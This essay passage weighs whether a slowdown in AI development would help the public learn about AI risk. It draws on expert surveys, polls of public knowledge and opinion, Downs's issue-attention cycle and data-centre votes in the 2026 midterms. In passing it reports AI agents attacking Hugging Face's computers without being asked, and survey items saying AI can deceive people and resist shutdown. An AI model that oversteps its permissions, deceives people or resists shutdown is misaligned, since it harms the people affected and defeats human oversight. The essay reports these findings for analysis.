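These figures may not represent the people who know most. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. The wording of questions also strongly affects the answers. Researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they put an even chance of automating every occupation at 2098, although the two events sound almost the same. If wording can shift the answer by 56 years, a single estimate of the chance of catastrophe deserves caution.

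Experts also mean different things by catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe by 2030 if current practice continued. The study's definition of catastrophe included both losses of more than $100 billion and a million deaths. The experts did not share a main worry either. Only 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among their top three concerns, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

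Some experts may disagree about the danger because they haven't studied it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey of 111 AI specialists, most of them academics, out of 1,090 emailed. Field asked how well they knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. This is one of the basic arguments for expecting a loss of control. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem.

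People who knew AI safety concepts worried more about AI. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not having read the research.

Field's data can't establish that reading causes concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, where they would have encountered both the terminology and the concern. Field also had participants read a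 short passage, which produced no clear change in their opinions. The most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

A much longer attempt to change minds did little better. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and spoke on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

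The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk, so argument does not explain all of that fall. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is wider than one would expect between two ordinary experts. But the sceptics hardly changed their estimates despite working four times as long as a voter who studies AI for 20 hours.

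People also fail to persuade each other on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint projects with their critics. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that helps explain why Rosenberg's two groups disagreed. Under the theorem, perfectly rational people who begin with the same beliefs and know each other's current estimates must end with the same estimate. Rosenberg's groups began with different beliefs. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. More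 facts about today's AI systems don't show which comparison is right.

### If nobody knows, the experts don't know either

If nobody can know whether a pause would help, a machine-learning professor has no better claim to decide than a truck driver. The impossibility of knowing therefore weakens the case for rule by the knowledgeable as much as the case for following public opinion.

Huemer rejects Plato's proposal for rule by experts because he thinks experts have a poor record. He is just as critical of majorities, whose decisions on controversial questions he compares to "drawing policies out of a hat".

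Advocates of a slowdown face the same difficulty. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers want to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. Their preference may reflect real knowledge of the danger, but it isn't evidence that a pause would reduce that danger. If nobody can know whether superintelligence is safe, the scientific agreement that the Statement on Superintelligence requires before its ban is lifted might never come, and the ban would become permanent.

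Experts keep an advantage on the parts of a question they can test. An engineer who has run thousands of trials of a model's safeguards knows more about them than any voter does. But whether to pause AI development depends on machine learning, economics and the intentions of the Chinese government, and few people are expert in all three. Voters also have a claim to be heard that doesn't depend on knowledge, because they would live with the result.

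### What more time could settle

*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the disputed points into definitions, facts, causes and moral principles. The passage of time can affect each kind of disagreement differently.

Factual questions are the easiest to settle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. If AI produced a proof and mathematicians checked it, that disagreement would end.

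Some tests could also change people's estimates of the danger. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The worried participants would relax somewhat if years passed without any.

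Yet the answer to that question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would turn out, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would develop lethal technologies or try to gain power. So two years of successful alignment research, which Amodei hopes a slowdown would allow, might reassure the people who now want the slowdown without changing the sceptics' minds.

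The sceptics' position is also open to criticism. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one reader pointed out that anyone who predicts something new must rely on theory, because there is no precedent to cite. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. Waiting until 2030 might show which group has forecast AI better up to then, but that group could be wrong about 2100.

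More evidence may not settle disputes about definitions. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report of the survey, says that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, while 3.9% thought that nobody could ever build one. Since they had access to the same models, part of the disagreement must be about what counts as a "wide range" of tasks.

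Moral disagreements are the least open to testing, and they affect how much the factual ones matter. A pause is worth its cost if

p × f × L > C

where p is the chance of catastrophe, f is the share of that risk which the pause would remove, L is how bad the catastrophe would be and C is the cost of the pause. Suppose that f is one tenth. With the concerned group's 20%, the pause is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than 50 times as bad as the pause. With the sceptics' 0.12%, it would have to be about 8,300 times as bad. Someone who counts the billions of people who might otherwise live in future centuries will say that it easily is. Someone who thinks mainly about patients waiting for treatments that AI might discover may not accept even the lower figure.

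One of Rosenberg's sceptics thought the gap between the groups made no practical difference. This participant wrote that a 1% chance that most of humanity dies deserved the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". People can therefore sometimes agree on policy without agreeing on the probability. But the inequality holds only if f is positive, and nobody can observe f in advance. If a pause held back careful companies while reckless ones carried on, f would be negative, and a larger p would make the pause worse.

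## What the public has learned about AI since 2023

More time may not settle the experts' disagreements, but it could teach voters what the experts already know. The years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 are a rough test of whether it would. Americans have had longer than the extra year or two that Amodei wants, along with heavy news coverage and free access to the technology. The test is rough because AI changed quickly during those years, so if people learned little, an advocate of a slowdown could fairly blame the pace of change.

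Pollsters have measured whether people have heard of AI, what they think of it, and whether they get facts about it right. Having an opinion about AI and knowing how it works don't always go together. For example, someone can want AI stopped without knowing how a chatbot works.

### Hearing about AI

In March 2023, 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, but few had tried it (Vogels, 2023, *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT*). By February 2026, 49% were using AI chatbots (The Next Web, 2026, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*). In the same survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, though about one in ten people thought of robots and science fiction.

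Awareness may have stopped rising since then. In February and March 2026, and again in June and July, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked roughly 1,300 adults how much they had "heard, read, or seen" about AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share answering "a moderate amount" or more was 78% in the first survey and 76% in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. In the summer survey, 47% of people who had not used AI in the past month had heard little or nothing about it, compared with 9% of heavy users.

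People also feel better informed than they did. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a stricter question, and 45% of the 1,397 adults interviewed in March said they felt they knew a great deal or a good amount.

In the Quinnipiac survey, 56% of respondents were confident that they could tell a real video from one made by AI, and 28% said they had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated, but neither figure measures what people know.

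### Getting facts right

The best early measure of public knowledge about AI is a quiz that Pew Research Center gave to 5,101 adults between 15 and 21 May 2023, reported in *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023). Asked how large language models such as ChatGPT come up with their answers, only 32% correctly said that the model creates a response from word patterns it has learned from internet text. Another 9% thought it searched the internet and summarised the top results, and 53% said they weren't sure. On a second question, 42% knew what a deepfake was and 50% weren't sure. IT Brew's *Americans are familiar with business of tech, less so with security* (2023) reports that 49% of college graduates answered the language-model question correctly, compared with 17% of people with no education beyond high school.

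About two thirds of the people who gave an answer on language models were right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing among the four options. Most of those who didn't know admitted it. That looks more like Downs's missing information than Caplan's comforting falsehoods, although a false belief about how a chatbot composes sentences would comfort few people. The result also counts against Friedman's view that voters are unaware of their ignorance, but only slightly, because Pew supplied the question, and noticing that you can't answer a question is much easier than thinking of it yourself.

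The widest test came later, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents went through 16 abilities and said whether AI already had each one, would have it within some number of years, or would never have it. The pollsters sorted people by score:

- 24% got at least 12 right.
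- 61% got between 8 and 11 right.
- 15% got 7 or fewer right.

One survey described the public's knowledge and experience of AI as "broad, but not deep". Many people recognised that AI can recommend films and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that AI can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. So the facts most relevant to losing control of AI were among the least known. However, the answer key is open to dispute on these items. A respondent who thought that AI resists shutdown only in artificial experiments might reasonably have answered that it can't yet do so, and would have been marked wrong.

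*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults from that same October. In it, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems (those that produce text or images) "can only do what humans tell them to do". A third disagreed and the rest took neither side. The statement is ambiguous. A person gave OpenAI's agents the task that ended in the attack on Hugging Face, so in one sense they were doing what they were told. But anyone who meant that AI never takes steps nobody asked for was wrong, as that attack showed nine months later. Repeating the question now would give some idea of how many people have learned from the incident.

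The same respondents knew much more about chatbots' mistakes. Of these, 74% agreed that a definitive answer from AI might still be wrong, and 68% rejected the claim that AI never makes things up when it is connected to the internet. About 53% had seen AI give a false answer that sounded real. Only 40% said they knew what people mean by AI "hallucinating", the usual term for such errors. Many had evidently learned that AI makes these errors without learning the term, probably by using chatbots.

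Downs's theory allows for this kind of learning because people who rely on a chatbot benefit from knowing when it fails. But daily use is unlikely to teach them that an AI system might try to avoid being switched off.

The 2023 and 2025 results can't be used to show progress. Agreeing with a true statement is easier than picking the right explanation out of four, and the earlier survey asked about how models work, while the later one asked about how they fail.

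### The longer record

Survey data on general political knowledge goes back much further than data on AI. In *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter compared answers to old survey questions with answers to the same questions in 1989. They found that the public's overall knowledge had stayed largely flat for decades, which agrees with Somin's account.

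When Pew repeated questions from 1989 in 2007, it found that Americans' knowledge had hardly changed overall, even though cable news and the internet had spread. The share who could name the vice president had fallen from 74% to 69%, while more people knew that the chief justice was a conservative. But in the Annenberg centre's annual civics survey, the share of adults who could name all three branches of the federal government rose from 26% in 2016 to 66% in 2023. Years of publicised conflict between presidents, Congress and the courts may explain the increase.

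These results suggest that what people hear repeatedly matters more than how many years pass. Facts that come up constantly can become widely known even if the general level of knowledge stays the same. AI also differs from the subjects in the older surveys because most people knew almost nothing about it at first. One would expect quick early gains, so a rise between 2023 and 2026 would be weaker evidence of continued learning than a similar rise on a familiar subject.

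### How opinions have moved

Opinion is easier to track because pollsters have repeated some questions. The longest comparison, in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026), uses Pew's question on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Faverio and Kikuchi) | 37% (2021) | 50% (June 2025) |
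| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% (Feb–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Opposes new data centres nearby (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% (Feb–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

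In Gallup's polling, the share of people hostile to AI dipped to 31% in 2025, then rose again to almost exactly its 2023 level. Measuring only from 2025 would therefore show a sharp rise in alarm, even though opinion has barely changed since 2023.

Views about the speed of AI development may also have changed little lately. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. In it, 64% said AI was moving too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. Nearly two thirds had already told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly. The attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's essay came between the two polls. Because the polls came from different pollsters, a small shift could have gone unnoticed, but a large one probably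 would not have.

Poll figures on extinction from AI depend heavily on the wording. In the ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, taken from 9 to 13 October 2026, 33% saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) puts the share at 40% among Democrats, 34% among independents and 24% among Republicans. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken a month earlier, that offered more options. In that poll, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The share of Americans who fear extinction is therefore 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on whether one counts only the first answer, the first two or all three.

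In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). It is hard to say what these respondents believe. One might call a 3% chance of extinction a high risk because the loss would be so great, while another might mean that extinction will probably happen. Many may have chosen an answer without having thought much about the question before.

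The clearest recent change in the table concerns data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. In Quinnipiac's polling, opponents cited electricity costs (72%), water use (64%) and noise (41%) among their reasons. People would bear these effects themselves, so they have a reason to pay attention.

### Whether knowledge brings worry

If learning the facts made people more worried about AI, a better-informed public would probably lean toward caution. Bryson Gillette's results seem to support the idea that knowledge increases worry. Among people with high scores on the 16 abilities, 79% thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of people with low scores.

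The connection exists partly because the test counted as correct the belief that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, which gives people more reason to be afraid. Low scorers were also less impressed by AI's benefits. Among them, 68% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. Some low scorers may have been less interested in the subject or answered carelessly, which would lower both their scores and their enthusiasm for any argument.

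People who claimed to know a lot differed from people who scored well. Among those who called their own knowledge advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. So a study that relies on self-ratings could reach the opposite conclusion from one that tests people. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier surveys in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can also be more concerned about particular risks. That fits the high scorers, who took both the benefits and the dangers more seriously.

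### What one evening of argument does

An event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 shows how quickly argument can shift people's views when they are willing to listen. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

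*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an event that about 180 people attended, 89 of whom completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was because the median can only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

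Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Their average estimate rose by 12 percentage points, and they became much more confident in it. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered them. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so the gap between newcomers and experts emerged during the evening.

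The audience was far from typical, since they had chosen to attend an evening talk with an alarming title and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soares and Kestin ran the survey and wrote the paper themselves, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Nobody tested the audience's knowledge before or after the talk, or surveyed them again a month later.

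Even with a perfect sample, the result wouldn't show whether the newcomers learned something true and adjusted their estimates sensibly, or went along with the first skilled advocate they heard and would have changed their estimates in the other direction after an hour with a skilled sceptic. A second event with a sceptical speaker, and a third with both, would help to separate learning from persuasion. The sceptics in Rosenberg's 2023 project heard both sides for a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their views, which suggests that an hour's effect on a newcomer is a poor guide to what that person would think after long study.

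### Whether opinion has outrun knowledge

Many people have formed opinions about AI without knowing much about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, only 1% weren't sure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In Pew's 2023 quiz, about half weren't sure how a chatbot produces an answer. The comparison is imperfect because Pew encouraged people to admit ignorance and most pollsters don't. Still, a gap that wide probably reflects a real difference between how easily people judge AI and how much they know about it.

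The surveys don't show whether opinion about AI has changed faster than knowledge of it. Some opinions have shifted by more than ten points and others have hardly shifted, but the surveys don't include comparable measures of knowledge at two dates. Knowledge may have risen a good deal since 2023 without anyone measuring it. Neither of Annenberg's 2026 surveys included a factual question about AI, and Dreksler and colleagues complained in January 2025 that the field lacked high-quality studies that track the same questions over time.

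Annenberg's researchers interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both 2026 surveys, so adding a few factual questions to each would have shown, at little expense, which individuals had learned something. The questions would need answers that don't change over time. Pew's 2023 question about language models is already out of date, because many chatbots now search the web before answering. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) describes a June 2026 question about whether the United States or China is more advanced in AI, but that answer could change within months. A better question would be "Has an AI system ever broken into a company's computers without anyone asking it to?", since the answer will stay the same however fast AI develops.

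## Whether public interest in AI risk lasts

People learn about a subject mostly while they are paying attention to it, so if interest in AI risk collapsed in the first few months of a slowdown, the public would learn very little in the rest of the extra time. Downs, the economist who explained why voters don't study politics, argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that Americans seldom concentrate on one domestic problem for long, even if it is serious and unsolved. He called this pattern of alarm and fading interest the issue-attention cycle, and attributed it more to the news media and boredom than to any change in the problem itself.

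### How interest rises and falls

The cycle has five stages, which vary in length but nearly always come in the same order. A blog post, Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), reprints Downs's description of them:

1. The problem exists, and some experts or campaigners are alarmed, but the public takes no notice. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be once people notice.
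2. A dramatic event, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alarms the public. For a while people are also confident that the country can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Drivers cause smog and traffic jams but want to keep their cars.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the problem so threatening that they avoid thinking about it, and some are bored. By then a newer problem is usually causing alarm.
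5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that governments created at the height of concern nearly always survive.

Downs didn't think every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do tend to have three features. Only a minority suffers from the problem, usually less than 15% of the population. The arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem is not exciting in itself, or has stopped being exciting. While television showed the riots every night, people were interested in their causes, but that interest fell sharply when the coverage stopped.

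AI risk is an extreme case of a problem with few sufferers, because nobody has yet suffered a large-scale loss of control over AI. A catastrophe would harm everyone, but Downs was writing about harm that people already feel, which is what holds their attention. Other effects of AI could harm many more people. If AI put a fifth of workers out of a job, the share of people suffering would be well above his 15%, even without counting their families.

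AI also has many beneficiaries. Chatbot users would lose only future improvements. Investors, employees of AI companies and towns that expect tax revenue from the industry are a powerful minority with more to lose.

Downs's theory gives little reason to expect public interest in AI to collapse as long as AI remains exciting. Companies release new models every few months and advertise them heavily, and a program that breaks into another company's computers makes a better news story than a poor bus service. But Downs allowed that a problem can lose its excitement, and a slowdown might have that effect on AI.

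### How well the theory has held up

Downs relied on his impressions of American politics and offered no measurements. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea with government records. They reasoned that a government that takes a problem seriously usually sets up or rearranges some body to deal with it, so they listed 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For the environment, 67% of the changes came in the 1970s.

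They also compared these peaks with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, government activity and public concern peaked in the same decade. In four others, government activity peaked in the decade after concern did. In the remaining area, welfare, government activity peaked first.

Downs had claimed that a problem gets more attention after its peak than it did before the public discovered it. Peters and Hogwood agreed, because in five policy areas they found 66% more activity after the peak decade than before it. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because their final "decade" lasted twelve and a half years and their first less than seven. Changes to welfare bodies rose from about one a year before the 1960s peak to two a year after it, but changes to transport bodies fell from about 2.2 a year to 1.8. Governments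 can also reorganise programmes that the public has forgotten, so this activity may not reflect public attention.

Peters and Hogwood noticed that Downs never made clear whether people discover the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. The order matters for any AI slowdown, because a law may never pass if people discover the cost first. If they discover it afterwards, a law and an agency will already exist when enthusiasm fades, and neither will disappear by itself.

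Polls on the environment, Downs's own example, partly support him. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviews a decade of them. When Americans were asked to choose from a list of ten the three problems that the government should attend to most, 17% included pollution in 1965 and 53% did in April 1970, just after the first Earth Day. Pollution then largely disappeared from the problems that people named without a list, as Downs would have predicted. Yet people became more worried about it. When the pollster Harris asked directly about air pollution, the share who called it "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, even though almost six in ten people thought that the country was making progress against pollution. In 1977, 47% said the government was spending too little on the environment and 11% said too much.

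Interest can also revive. The environmental writer Donella Meadows described watching the media go through the whole cycle twice on the environment, from discovery to exaggeration to backlash to silence. Some problems hold attention for years. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) set out to explain how AIDS did so when most critics accused the media of a short attention span.

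Events and conflict probably explain much of the difference. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who argues that journalists stop covering a subject unless new events bring them back to it. He adds that they find it hard to write a story about agreement, so a policy question tends to stay in the news only when the parties are fighting over it.

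Public attention to a problem also depends on what other problems compete with it. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a record of its polls since 2001, shows that 86% of Americans named an economic problem as the most important in February 2009, during the financial crisis. In July 2020, only 9% did, even though about a tenth of the workforce was unemployed, presumably because the pandemic had drawn attention away from other problems. This strongly supports Downs's view that attention can change independently of conditions.

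The theory's main weakness is that people can use it to explain any outcome. They can say the problem was dull if interest falls, or exciting if interest lasts. Anyone who uses the theory to predict that the public will tire of AI risk has to say in advance why AI will become dull.

### Attention to AI risk since 2023

Three events related to AI risk made headlines in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

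Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for signs of these events in internet search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2023 to autumn 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager.

The search data may make 2023 look quieter than it was. Such figures usually show searches relative to the busiest period, so a big spike in 2025 can make a smaller one in 2023 hard to see. People worried by the open letters may also have searched for something other than "AI extinction", or read the news without searching. Still, the letters evidently did not lead large numbers of people to look for more information. Public interest in AI catastrophe therefore seems to have stayed in Downs's opening stage, with experts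 alarmed and most of the public paying little attention, rather than surging in 2023 and then lapsing.

Trippenbach and colleagues report a similar result from a June 2025 survey, in which about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In various polls, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that share was steady. Many people who worry about something when a pollster raises it don't think about it otherwise.

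In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public. Messages about extinction came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers want to build public pressure for regulation and were looking for messages that would do so. Their test therefore measured what might move people to act, but not what people would keep thinking about.

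They also discuss an awkward case, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that changed public opinion although most of its viewers had never experienced anything like a nuclear attack. They attribute this to people having seen pictures of Hiroshima and to millions remembering the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, real incidents could do the same for AI.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, AI companies paused some of their own work, and in September Amodei called publicly for a slower pace. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's top problem. Under 1% named computers or technology in May, June and July. The figure was 1% in August and September, but it had also been 1% in April, before these events. In a poll of 1,000 people, 1% is ten people, so two or three different answers could account for the whole change. The incidents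 may have drawn a lot of attention, but they didn't lead many people to name AI as the country's top problem.

### Why polls disagree about how much AI matters

Salience is the weight people give to an issue compared with other issues, and polls in 2026 differ widely on how salient AI is. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation that opposes most restrictions on AI, compares several of them. In an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, under 1% of the electorate said that AI and data centres were the most important issue in their vote for Congress. When Gallup had voters rank eleven issues, AI and data centres came tenth. But 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called them a crucial or major factor in their vote.

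Much of the disagreement comes from the questions asked. Gallup's monthly question is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). People answer in their own words, so AI has to be among the first things that come to mind. A woman who fears AI will take her job might answer "jobs", and a man whose electricity bill has risen since a data centre opened nearby might answer "the cost of living". Neither would be counted under computers and technology. The 1% therefore leaves out some people who are worried about AI, but it fairly measures how many think of AI first.

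A list reminds survey respondents of issues they would otherwise forget and has them weigh those issues against each other. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. AI had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. A rank depends on what else is on the list. If a pollster splits the economy into wages, rents, petrol and food, AI can fall several places even if concern about it hasn't changed.

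Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Voters rated each issue separately, so they could call the cost of living, corruption and AI all crucial. According to the Cato Institute, AI came last among the issues in several of NBC's exit polls. An issue can be a major factor for more than half of voters and still matter less to them than every other issue on the list.

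*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this probably isn't independent confirmation. In 2025, the firm SSRS ran a single exit poll for NBC, CBS and four other news organisations (CBS News, 2025). If the networks shared a poll again in 2026, their matching figures come from the same responses.

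The polls also sample different people. Gallup interviews adults in general, whereas an exit poll covers only midterm voters, who tend to follow politics more closely. These voters had just been through a campaign in which several candidates talked constantly about data centres.

### Data centres and catastrophe

Reports of the exit poll describe its question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin refer only to data centres, whereas The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* refers to "AI and data centers". If the question combined them, a voter's answer doesn't show whether they were thinking about water supplies or human extinction.

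Other evidence suggests that few voters were thinking about extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their community. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned damage to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers, the only one of these answers that could include fear of catastrophe.

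The issues voters decided at the polls were also local. They voted on 41 data centre measures in ten states, including 21 in Ohio, and went against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures included bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use and requirements for a public vote before construction. These all concern where and how companies build, so voters did not need a view on whether people could lose control of AI to decide them.

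Opposition to data centres is also linked to people's views of AI itself, not only to local complaints. CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good were opposed to a data centre nearby, while people who think it will help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings represent voters' fears of being replaced by AI and losing their livelihoods. Data centres are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see and vote against. But even the fears Steinhauser describes are mainly economic, as are those in the Blue Rose survey, where nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI.

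It is uncertain how much data centres changed the results. The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. An analyst quoted by The Free Press Journal thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) instead describes a referendum on Trump in which voters were mainly unhappy about prices and the economy. The CBS reading fits the polls better, since voters ranked AI below living costs whenever pollsters made them choose.

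The extinction figures are more relevant than the exit polls to whether the public will learn about AI risk. Jain found that 25% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not count AI among their two most important issues. So the midterms are good evidence that Americans now care about AI's effects on their neighbourhoods and jobs, but weak evidence that they are paying attention to its worst dangers.

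### What a slowdown would do to attention

A slowdown would stop some of the events that keep AI in the news. Which ones would depend on what governments slowed. If they halted the training of more capable models, there would be far fewer product launches and fewer accidents during testing, like the attack on Hugging Face. But existing chatbots would still be running, and stories like Adam Raine's would continue. Employers would go on replacing workers with the models they already had, and companies would still need data centres to serve their customers.

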